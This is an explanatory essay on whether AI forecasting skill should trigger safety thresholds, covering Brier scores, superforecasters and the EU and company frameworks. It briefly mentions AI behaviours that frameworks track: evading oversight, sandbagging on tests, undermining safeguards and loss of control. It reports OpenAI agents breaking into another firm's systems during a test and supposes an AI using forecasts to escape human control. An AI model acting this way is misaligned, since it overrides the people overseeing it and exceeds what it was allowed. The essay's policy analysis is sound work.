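# Setting danger thresholds for AI forecasting ability

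## What forecasting skill is and what a danger threshold does

Forecasting means stating in advance how likely an event is. People have long forecast elections, wars, prices and epidemics. In the past few years, AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it) have begun to make forecasts too, and their accuracy has risen quickly. Developers and governments already treat some AI abilities, especially in biology and computer hacking, as dangerous past a certain level, and they tie safeguards to that level. Whether forecasting ability should have such a level is a newer and much less settled question. Answering it requires understanding both how to measure forecasting skill and how danger thresholds work, two subjects that are rarely studied together.

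### Judgmental forecasting

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, distinguishes statistical from judgmental forecasting. Statistical forecasting builds a mathematical model from tables of numbers or from simulation, while judgmental forecasting weighs news, reports and past experience to arrive at a probability. In the report's example, a firm can model next year's price for a piece of real estate from the prices of similar properties. If a newspaper reports that a nearby building has started to tilt, the table won't include that fact, but a person still knows at once which way the price will go.

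Weather models are statistical. They compute the same quantities for the same places every day, and their makers soon learn how far off they were. Political forecasters don't have so many repeated cases to learn from. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, compare a psychiatrist, who can draw on records of thousands of patients, with an intelligence analyst who has to say how the Syrian civil war will spill over its borders. The analyst has only a few other civil wars to draw on, and they resemble it imperfectly. Forecasting without good records calls for human judgment. Where good records exist, statistical models usually tie or beat it, a finding that goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl.

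The border is blurry in practice. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes half its questions from data series such as inflation rates and counts of riots, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

A forecaster needs a question that somebody can later settle. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) includes a question, dated 1 July 2026, about whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter. A release from the Office for National Statistics on 13 August settles it. The forecaster answers only with a number between 0 and 1.

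### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination, which statisticians also call resolution, is the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to separate events that will happen from events that won't, or the other way around. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster might give 60% to every event that goes on to happen and 40% to every event that doesn't. She separates the two perfectly, but nobody should take her numbers at face value, because the events she calls 60% likely always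 happen. As Wang and colleagues note, a decision that weighs a probability against downsides needs the probability itself to be right.

Bad calibration is much easier to repair than bad discrimination. Anyone who notices the second forecaster's habit can change her 60% forecasts to near-certainties, but no adjustment to a list of identical 30% forecasts will show which days are wet. Alur and colleagues found that language models tend to pull their forecasts towards 50%, so that an event with a true chance of 85% gets a forecast of perhaps 60%. A simple formula that moves the probabilities back away from 50% often makes them much more accurate. Poor calibration in a model's raw output is therefore weak evidence against the possibility that its forecasting ability might be dangerous.

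The usual measure, the Brier score, reflects both qualities. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau devised it for rain forecasts and published it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

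Take a forecast of 70%. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. When 70% is the true chance, the average works out at 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying anything else about the same event makes the average worse:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
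| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The squared term is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster who wants the best expected score should report what she believes. Brier intended this, because he was unhappy with scoring systems that tempted weathermen to forecast something other than what they thought would occur.

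The guarantee applies to expected scores, not rankings. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025, when both presidential candidates are equally likely to win the election. If he picks one winner and makes all his other forecasts as if that candidate will win, he fails completely half the time. The other half of the time, he does so well that he is more likely to rank first than an honest forecaster.

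(A warning about units. Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones, and some papers on forecasting tournaments do the same. Wang and colleagues use a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which puts the person who always says 50% at 50 and a perfect forecaster at 100.)

The other term in the formula, q(1 − q), remains however skilled the forecaster is, so a raw Brier score can't be interpreted without knowing how hard the questions were. On events with a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who knows every chance exactly still averages 0.21. On events with a true chance of 95%, a less skilled forecaster who says 80% each time averages 0.07, which looks three times better. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of rain, which is harder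 to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

AI forecasters' scores also depend on which questions they answer. Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076 on a set of ForecastBench questions and 0.1258 on a harder set drawn from prediction markets, where traders bet on events. A year later, Wang and colleagues tested agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best agent's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of constant 50% forecasts, which gives a Brier score of about 0.17. Because the questions were different, this worse score doesn't show that AI forecasting declined between 2025 and 2026.

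A forecaster can also exploit this. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster whose average score is p(1 − p) should skip every question with a true chance between p and 1 − p, even when she knows that chance exactly. With an average of 0.09, she should skip every question between 10% and 90%, a range that includes most questions worth asking.

ForecastBench's remedy is a difficulty-adjusted score. Bastani and colleagues estimate how hard each question was, using the market's error for questions from prediction markets and a statistical model of question and forecaster effects for the rest. The adjusted score penalizes a bad miss less if the question was hard and gives less credit for a good forecast if it was easy. The adjustment is an estimate, though, and it is less reliable when two forecasters have fewer questions in common.

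### Superforecasters

The standard for human skill comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The best-known earlier evidence came from a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He found that the experts were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But they took part anonymously and had nothing to win, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*. In IARPA's contest, by contrast, five university-based groups competed for the best Brier score by putting probabilities on questions that ranged from the price of crude oil to clashes between China and Japan.

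The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers, won every year for four years. It began with some 2,200 volunteers. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2%, sixty people, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters. If luck had produced their results, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of that, and the sixty beat every other group by a wide margin. Volunteers chose their own questions, so the researchers standardised scores within each question to keep anyone from gaining by picking easy ones. Better discrimination explained a large part of the lead, and presumably so did effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question as news came in, while members of ordinary teams made 1.6.

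The timing of a forecast affected its accuracy about as much as the forecaster's skill did. On questions that stayed open for a month or more, superforecasters' average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.125 in the first week to 0.035 in the last, after halving the published figures to fit the modern scale. Ordinary teams with training in probability went from 0.20 to 0.08, so they were more accurate in the last week than superforecasters were in the first.

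How much of the superforecasters' performance came from their own ability is still open to argument. The sixty received able teammates and a flattering title at the same time, and Tetlock and colleagues planned experiments to test how regular forecasters would do with a similar title. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the same tournaments, concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". The word therefore refers to a rank within a particular crowd, reached under particular working conditions, rather than a fixed level of accuracy.

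### What an AI forecaster is

An AI forecaster is typically a language model set up to search for information, draft several forecasts and combine them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes a 2024 system that already had this design. In Alur and colleagues' version, several copies of the model research the question independently, and each can base its next search on what it last found. Each copy then produces a probability and an explanation of its reasoning. Single runs are erratic, because one copy may miss a key article and another may use the wrong base rate (how often such things have happened before). A further copy, acting as supervisor, therefore looks for points on which the drafts disagree, runs more searches to settle them and produces one forecast. The stretching formula described earlier then corrects that forecast. When the researchers had a model read all the drafts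 and decide without further searches, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than a plain average.

Much of the skill, then, comes from how a system is built around the model. Wang and colleagues tested eight models with and without search. A model's accuracy without search had no clear relation to how much search helped it, but the number of pages it read correlated closely with the gain. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that several systems now match superforecasters on that benchmark, within statistical error. Building a strong system can also take little time and money. A September 2026 feature in the Hindustan Times reports that the bot that won that summer's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and machines, took its developer under 150 hours and a couple of thousand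 dollars. It beat four startups with more than $15 million between them. A developer who tests only the bare model before release may therefore be testing something weaker than what a customer can build from it by working evenings for a month.

### Capability thresholds and red lines

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires specified safeguards. Setting one takes four steps:

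1. Describe a harm.
2. Name an ability that would enable it.
3. Set a test for that ability.
4. Decide in advance which result will trigger which safeguards.

The easiest example is from biology. The harm is that someone with a little scientific training makes and releases a dangerous pathogen, killing many people. The ability is guiding such a person through the practical laboratory work that most beginners fail at. To test for it, the developer might give two groups of novices harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, with one group using the model and the other only the internet. If the group with the model succeeds much more often, the developer must filter dangerous requests, guard the model's files against theft and restrict access before any release.

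The comparison group is needed to measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the other means available. A model that recites a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. The harm is specified first because it determines what to measure and how high a score is too high. A tester who starts from an existing test can set the threshold anywhere, but will struggle to explain why a model just above it needs costly safeguards and a model just below it does not. The trigger is fixed in advance because a company with a finished and expensive model has a strong incentive to find the result less alarming than it expected.

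Each step in the chain can fail. A model might do well on written questions about laboratory work but be unable to help a novice in the lab, in which case the test didn't measure the relevant ability. Or the model might have the ability, but some other obstacle, such as the difficulty of getting materials, might prevent the harm.

A red line prohibits a capability or use regardless of safeguards, whereas a threshold allows a developer to release a model with, for example, strong biological skills once the safeguards are in place. A rule against helping anyone build a biological weapon would be a red line. A red line around a use doesn't require measuring skill, because it covers clumsy help as well as expert help. A red line around a capability does require a test, and that test must be far more reliable than one for a threshold, because a mistaken result would forbid the harmless uses of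 the ability along with the harmful ones.

For forecasting, the third step, testing the ability, seems nearly finished because there is already a scoring rule that rewards honesty, along with public benchmarks and a well-known human group for comparison. Little has been done on the steps before it. A good probability for an election or an oil price harms nobody by itself, so anyone setting a threshold would have to specify what somebody does with the forecast and whom that harms. They would also have to specify whether the ability that enables the harm is general accuracy or something narrower, such as an AI's ability to predict the effects of its own actions or the conclusions of its inspectors. Only then could anyone judge whether a Brier score measures the right ability, or which safeguards a bad result should trigger.

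## How current AI safety frameworks treat forecasting

Regulators and AI companies have published several frameworks that name the abilities they consider dangerous. The European Union's framework includes forecasting only as something for companies to consider when they look for risks. OpenAI has no danger threshold for forecasting. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are not known to have one, though there is less evidence about those two companies.

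### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, because those models may pose "systemic risk", meaning serious harm that could spread widely through society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the expert groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary but gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) links to the official text and lists the signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter.

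Appendix 1.3.1 of the chapter lists fourteen capabilities that might be sources of systemic risk, and the seventh is "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising". Others include hacking and weapons skills, recognising a test, and evading human oversight. Being on the list doesn't mean that the drafters thought a capability was dangerous by itself, because the list also includes using tools and handling images and sound, which most commercial models can do.

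Appendix 1.4 is much shorter. It has four "specified" risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents (CBRN for short);
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence;
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Forecasting is not among them. A company that signs the Code must still consider forecasting when it lists the systemic risks its model might pose and analyses where they could come from. If it concludes that forecasting doesn't contribute to any systemic risk, it has no further duties on the subject, so it doesn't have to measure how well the model forecasts, decide what level would be too high or publish a score.

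A company can't dismiss cyber offence in the same way. It must write scenarios in which the harm happens, test the model with state-of-the-art methods, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It may go ahead with the model only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, and it must explain that judgment to the EU's AI Office.

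Forecasting could still end up with a threshold under the Code. The Code's examples of other risks to consider include threats to economic security and democratic processes, and the concentration of power. Suppose a company decides that its model threatens economic security because it would let a small group predict markets and politics consistently better than everyone else. The company would then have to analyse that risk and define when it would be unacceptable. It could do so with tiers of forecasting ability or, if tiers didn't suit the risk, with another criterion. The Code doesn't allow that alternative for the four specified risks.

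Forecasting skill can also contribute to a risk that a framework already names. A model might draft fifty versions of a political message and send the one it predicts will change the most minds. A test of harmful manipulation that measures changes in people's beliefs would reflect that skill, even if it didn't score the model's forecasts directly.

(Discussions of the Code also use "forecasting" in another sense. Companies must estimate when their future models will reach higher tiers, and CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of signatories about these estimates. The forecasts there are about AI models, not by them.)

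### An earlier list with forecasting in it

Bengio and Markus Anderljung, another leader of the drafting, had earlier co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), which treats success at forecasting as a possible warning sign. The paper argues that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to train and release them. The nine capabilities it lists include long-horizon planning, which means making plans with many steps and adapting them when something goes wrong. They also include political strategy, the social modelling and planning needed to gain and use political influence. The paper's example of a model with this capability is one that scores highly in forecasting competitions on global affairs or political negotiations.

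A forecasting competition tests only part of what the frameworks describe. A good political journalist may predict every vote in a parliament without being able to change one, because predicting votes requires understanding politicians but not planning how to influence them. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't tell how governments will behave is unlikely to be a good political strategist. Poor forecasting scores were therefore once some reassurance. AI systems now forecast well, which removes that reassurance but doesn't show that they have the other abilities the frameworks describe.

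Shevlane and colleagues also left many generally useful abilities off their list, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, although these could help with almost any harm. Forecasting is hard to classify because it is nearly as widely useful as browsing but more directly useful for outmanoeuvring other people. Shevlane and colleagues expected the most dangerous situations to involve several capabilities together, which suggests that they wouldn't have treated a high forecasting score alone as alarming.

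At least one important set of tests soon left out political strategy, and it did not include forecasting either. In 2024 Mary Phuong, one of the paper's authors, and her colleagues tested Google's Gemini models for dangerous capabilities. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a later paper on testing AI agents, the tests covered five areas, which were persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and CBRN risks.

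Toby Shevlane later co-founded Mantic, a company that aims for superhuman accuracy in judgmental forecasting so that people can make better decisions. In November 2025 he told Robert de Neufville, in *Telling the Future*, that within a few months it would no longer be clear that systems like Mantic's were worse than professional human forecasters. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether that accuracy could be dangerous. He may have changed his mind since 2023, or nobody may have asked him. He may also think that forecasting is harmless without the other capabilities on the list, which would be consistent with the paper.

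### What the companies' own frameworks cover

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two threshold levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed the lower levels that year, as Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. That description makes the potential harm clear, which a good score on election forecasts would not.

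OpenAI also has a list of "research categories" for abilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet qualify for a threshold. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists the current categories as long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. Forecasting and political strategy are not on this list either. The list covers the areas OpenAI was focusing on, not everything it had considered, so forecasting's absence is only weak evidence that the company looked at it and decided it was safe.

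OpenAI's treatment of persuasion is a useful comparison, because persuasion is also an everyday skill that becomes harmful in some uses. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, set thresholds for persuasion, but the 2025 version removed them. OpenAI decided instead to restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, investigate misuse, and rely on its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency. OpenAI's rules on persuasion cover behaviour and use, and they apply however persuasive a model is.

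Thirteen months later, OpenAI again had thresholds for something close to persuasion. OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit the EU Code and a new Californian law, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new framework has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks the Code specifies. OpenAI probably included tiers for manipulation because the Code requires them. If so, its choice of thresholds depends partly on what regulators ask for, and it could add one for forecasting for the same reason.

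Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* describes the change but mistakenly attributes the framework to OpenAI. The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy addressed catastrophes such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *ANCHOR* reports that the definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that wouldn't have happened without it. Harm from forecasts would rarely qualify, because a person usually has to act on the forecast first. Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google and Anthropic have both signed the EU Code, which commits them to measurable tiers for manipulation regardless of their own policies, but they have no such commitment for forecasting.

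Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its AI agents broke into another AI company's systems during a test. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing thresholds to Astra. Its more recent safety work has focused on containment, monitoring and alignment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), from November, describes training models without live internet access and requiring a safety review before a model moves to its next stage.

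InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a newer proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for common standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They would set the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. Perplexity is somewhat related to forecasting, since a model that predicts text well has usually learned a lot about the world. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't capture the benefits of search, because a model's perplexity is the same whether or not the model can look things up.

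### Forecasting against OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published the criteria that it uses to decide which capabilities should have thresholds. Although they may not survive the rewrite, they are the clearest available test of whether forecasting belongs on the list. In the 2025 version, they amount to the following:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm |
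| Measurable | There is a test, or someone could build one, whose results closely track the potential for that harm |
| Severe | The harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | The same harm isn't already possible without frontier AI, at that scale, at that cost or for that actor |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right |

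A capability has to meet all five, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out.

Forecasting probably meets the plausibility standard. A faction that could reliably predict how generals, judges and rival parties would react to each of its moves would find it easier to seize power. But the standard is easy to meet, because someone could make a similar case for spreadsheets. It is harder to show that forecasting would determine whether the faction succeeds, because the faction also needs money, supporters and people willing to carry out its orders.

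Forecasting scores mostly rank forecasters against one another, so measurability may not be the easiest criterion to meet, even though much work has gone into scoring forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that scores have an absolute meaning only when the comparison includes groups whose ability people already understand, such as CIA analysts or the general public. The results also depend on which systems are compared. In May 2026, standard AI models were still well below professional forecasters on the website Metaculus, but the chart showing this left out systems built specially for forecasting.

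A more basic problem is that OpenAI's criterion requires a test that tracks the potential for harm, and a test can measure forecasting very precisely without doing that. Two models might have the same average score even though one is excellent at forecasting inflation and mediocre at forecasting military decisions, and the other is the reverse. That difference should matter to someone worried about a coup or an invasion. A test focused on the questions most relevant to harm might meet the criterion, but the general accuracy that existing benchmarks measure does not.

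Whether the harm would be severe depends largely on how severe harm is defined. If a fund uses better forecasts to beat other traders, most of its profit comes from their losses, and little value is destroyed. If a government invades a neighbour because its forecasts show that nobody will intervene, thousands of people could die, but the forecasts would be only one cause among many. The strongest candidate for severe harm may be a group that uses forecasting to gain lasting political control without much violence. That might not kill anyone or cost much money, so it could fall short of OpenAI's definition. Shevlane and colleagues define extreme risk more broadly, to include disruption of the political order, such as the public losing power on a large scale. A sceptic and a supporter of a forecasting threshold could therefore agree about what would happen but disagree about whether it was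 severe.

(OpenAI's other framework has a lower bar. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* puts it at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Forecasting would clear that more easily, but so would many other capabilities.)

Whether AI forecasting advice is "net new" depends on who uses it and how. Governments and large investment funds could already hire superforecasters, commission surveys and watch prediction markets, so AI gives them a cheaper version of something they had. A small organisation couldn't afford any of this, but it could afford a bot like the one that won the Metaculus Cup. AI can also answer far more questions than a human team. The advice is therefore new for small actors and for plans that need thousands of forecasts a day. But the "net new" criterion applies to the harm, and excellent forecasts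 don't give a small organisation an army or a central bank. The actors who have those things are mostly the ones who already had good forecasters.

The last criterion is the hardest for forecasting to meet. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital within minutes, and nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is spreading. An advantage in forecasting usually builds up through many decisions over months or years, which gives competitors time to buy similar systems, regulators time to investigate, and voters time to change their minds. The best counterexamples are political control too secure to reverse and an AI system that uses its predictions to escape human control. In both, the harm may be permanent by the time anyone notices it. But OpenAI could reasonably answer that planning, autonomy or manipulation would cause most of the damage, and that it would be better to set thresholds for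 those capabilities.

Since a capability has to meet all five criteria, general forecasting ability fails OpenAI's test even if it is assumed to meet the ones for severity and novelty. It might still qualify under the EU Code, where speed and irreversibility make a risk more worrying but aren't required for it to count as systemic. A slow, reversible harm qualifies if it comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. A company could therefore be right to leave forecasting out of the Preparedness Framework and still have to address it under the EU Code.

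## Why the same forecasts serve helpful and harmful ends

A red line on forecasting accuracy, which would ban AI systems that forecast better than a set level, would go further than any existing framework. The main argument against it starts from the fact that forecasting is dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves good and bad purposes. It goes like this:

1. Most uses of accurate forecasts are beneficial.
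2. A harmful use needs the same forecast as a helpful one.
3. A request for a forecast doesn't reveal which use the person has in mind.
4. Limiting accuracy would therefore destroy more good than the harm it prevented.

Besides the premises, the conclusion depends on how much forecasts help and how bad their worst uses are. For example, most people who ask a chatbot about viruses are harmless, and a student's question can look just like an attacker's, but the harm from one successful attacker could outweigh the benefit to all the students.

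### One forecast, two users

Suppose a system estimates the chance that fewer than 500 votes will decide the election in each district of a country. A charity could use the list to decide where to help people register. A group that wants to keep its opponents' supporters from voting could use it to decide where to spread false information about polling hours. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, expects political consultants to ask AI forecasters for a candidate's chance of winning if the campaign runs a particular advertisement. The forecaster would make this forecast the same way whether or not the advertisement was honest.

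Forecasting startups try to predict when the Strait of Hormuz will reopen to shipping, according to Hürriyet Daily News. An airline needs this forecast to decide how much fuel to buy in advance, and so does a trader who plans to hoard fuel until customers are desperate.

Conflict forecasting is the most serious case. If a forecast gives a 60% chance of fighting in a district within a month, a relief agency can use it to decide where to put supplies, and an armed group can use it to see where people expect the defences to fail. *Predicting the onset of armed conflict*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tracks emerging science, also warns that combatants might misuse the data behind such forecasts. Even the relief agency's use carries some risk. Fabian Halfpap argues in Anticipation Hub's *Is anticipatory action in conflict situations compatible with humanitarian principles?* that visible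 preparations could lead one side to attack early.

The two users' needs diverge as the questions become more detailed. The relief agency can work with a forecast that names only a district and a month, because it mostly has to decide where to send its lorries. The armed group also wants to know which road the garrison will leave unguarded and how the army will respond if the group attacks on a particular night. The agency has little reason to ask that last question, which concerns the effects of the group's own attack. The charity doesn't need to know how many voters a given lie would keep at home, either. The second premise is therefore true of broad forecasts but weaker for the detailed ones that would help an attacker most. This counts against limiting accuracy in general but still allows restrictions on certain questions.

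Humanitarian researchers have already faced this choice. *An Agenda for Expanding Forecast-Based Action to Situations of Conflict* (Wagner and Jaime, 2020) describes a project in which the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative studied satellite images of the Sudan-South Sudan border in 2010 and 2011, looking for massing troops and threats to civilians. The researchers decided that releasing the images carried too high a risk of helping armed groups, so they controlled who saw the information. The images showed the present rather than the future, but forecasts pose the same dilemma.

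### How much good forecasts do

Most uses of forecasts are plausibly beneficial, but it is hard to show how much good they do. The best-known public conflict forecasting system is VIEWS, the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System, which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University. It is a purpose-built statistical system rather than a language model, and every month it publishes free forecasts of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023.

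That record is less impressive than it sounds, because many wars last for years and repeating the previous year's list would also get several right. Changes in the forecasts may be more useful than the rankings. Late in 2025, VIEWS's projected death toll for Sudan in 2026 more than doubled within a month, to 4,300. An aid agency could treat that increase as a warning, even though the figure was below the 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025.

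More than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS datasets over 5,500 times in 2025 from one United Nations data platform alone, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026). The British, German and Canadian governments also use the forecasts. But because the subject is politically sensitive, PRIO rarely learns what anyone does with them. The main exception is a scheme with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, which would release money for early action against food crises when a conflict index crosses a set threshold. That scheme has not launched yet, so PRIO can't measure how many lives the forecasts save.

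Cases where aid agencies acted on a forecast provide better evidence. Wagner and Jaime report that before Kenya's 2017 election, a network of agencies worked through three scenarios for violence and released £300,000 for food, stores of supplies and peace messages on local radio. One of the scenarios came true, and the agencies returned part of the money because some of the violence they had feared didn't happen. In July 2020, a UN emergency fund released $5.2 million to prepare for floods forecast in Bangladesh. Both cases show that a forecast can be worth having even when the event is uncertain, but neither shows what AI adds, because Kenya's forecasts came from human experts and Bangladesh's from flood models.

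Epidemic forecasting fits the first premise better than conflict forecasting. A hospital that expects flu admissions to double in three weeks can postpone routine operations and call in more staff, but an attacker would gain very little from the same forecast.

AI's clearest contribution so far is making forecasts cheaper. In July 2026 Alexander used a system from the company FutureSearch to estimate the probability that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The estimate was 7%, and it took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system's was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. A team of human superforecasters costs tens of thousands of dollars and takes several weeks, according to Alexander, while even $20,000 would pay for 2,500 of the AI forecasts.

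Similar answers can still be wrong, and nobody will know about the colds until 2040. Warren Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, replied to Alexander that the excitement had gone well beyond what anyone had measured. Hatch works for Good Judgment, which sells human superforecasters' predictions, so he has a commercial interest in the question. But even if a human team would have done somewhat better, an $8 forecast could help a rural clinic or a small charity, and it could help a small militia in the same way.

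### What a request gives away

A single question about fighting in a district reveals almost nothing about the person asking it. Sometimes the purpose stays hidden even afterwards, as PRIO's experience with friendly governments shows. PRIO also supplied the training data for a contest in which Canada's defence department and armed forces invited teams to forecast deaths in future wars. PRIO describes the contest as support for preventing conflict, which may well be right, but an army could use similar models to plan operations.

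An AI company usually sees more than one question, though. It may know who holds the account, and it can see uploaded documents and follow-up questions. Someone who uploads a plan to bribe three officials and asks how likely each is to report the bribe has revealed their purpose. A more careful plotter would divide the plan into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts, or run a model privately, where no company can read the requests. Monitoring would therefore catch careless people and some impatient ones. The third premise is strong for published forecasts and single questions, but much weaker for long conversations about someone's plans.

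### What a limit on accuracy would cost

How much good a limit would prevent depends on what people could do with better forecasts. The World Resources Institute's dataset page *Conflict Forecast* (2024) warns that half of the conflict predictions from one early-warning tool are false positives. An aid agency that acts on ten such warnings would send help to five places that turn out not to need it. If only two of the ten were false, the same budget would reach eight places in need instead of five. Designers accept some false alarms because a tool that avoids them will also miss more wars, but a more accurate forecaster could reduce both kinds of error.

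There is also evidence that aid agencies lack the means to act on warnings more than they lack information. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, by staff of the Danish Refugee Council and two other aid organisations, reports that only a small fraction of the 262 active schemes for acting on forecasts in 2025 dealt with conflict. It argues that there are plenty of warnings but too few plans and too little money agreed in advance. The EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, also wants a stronger link between warning and action, and cautions against trusting forecasts too much. If agencies leave good warnings unused, a limit on accuracy would hinder them less than the dual-use argument assumes.

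But the two problems are connected. Wagner and Jaime found that some governments hesitate to act early because they fear wasting scarce money on a forecast that proves wrong. Fewer false alarms would reduce that fear. The Danish Refugee Council's approach also relies on an AI-supported model, which predicts which districts will have unusually large increases in displacement. People living there then watch for signs such as disrupted markets or more activity by armed groups. A less accurate model would pick the wrong districts more often. So better forecasts would probably help relief work, but slowly, and only if agencies also change how they spend money.

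Some users can act on forecasts faster than others. Veniamin Veselovsky, who co-founded the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers, because they act fast when they see a chance to make money. A small conspiracy can also act quickly, because it doesn't need a donor's approval. For the next few years, the people who gain most from better forecasts may be those who can act on them quickly rather than those who would do the most good with them. This possibility is a real weakness in the case for leaving forecasting accuracy unrestricted.

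But a limit would be hard to enforce on the quick movers. The winner of this summer's Metaculus Cup built his bot cheaply, mostly from parts anyone can get. A fund or an intelligence agency could do the same out of public view, while clinics and charities were left with the weakened product. Veselovsky already worries that Russia or China may have better systems, and United Nations University warns that unequal technology could make conflict forecasting a tool of great-power dominance. A limit that only law-abiding companies obeyed would make both problems worse.

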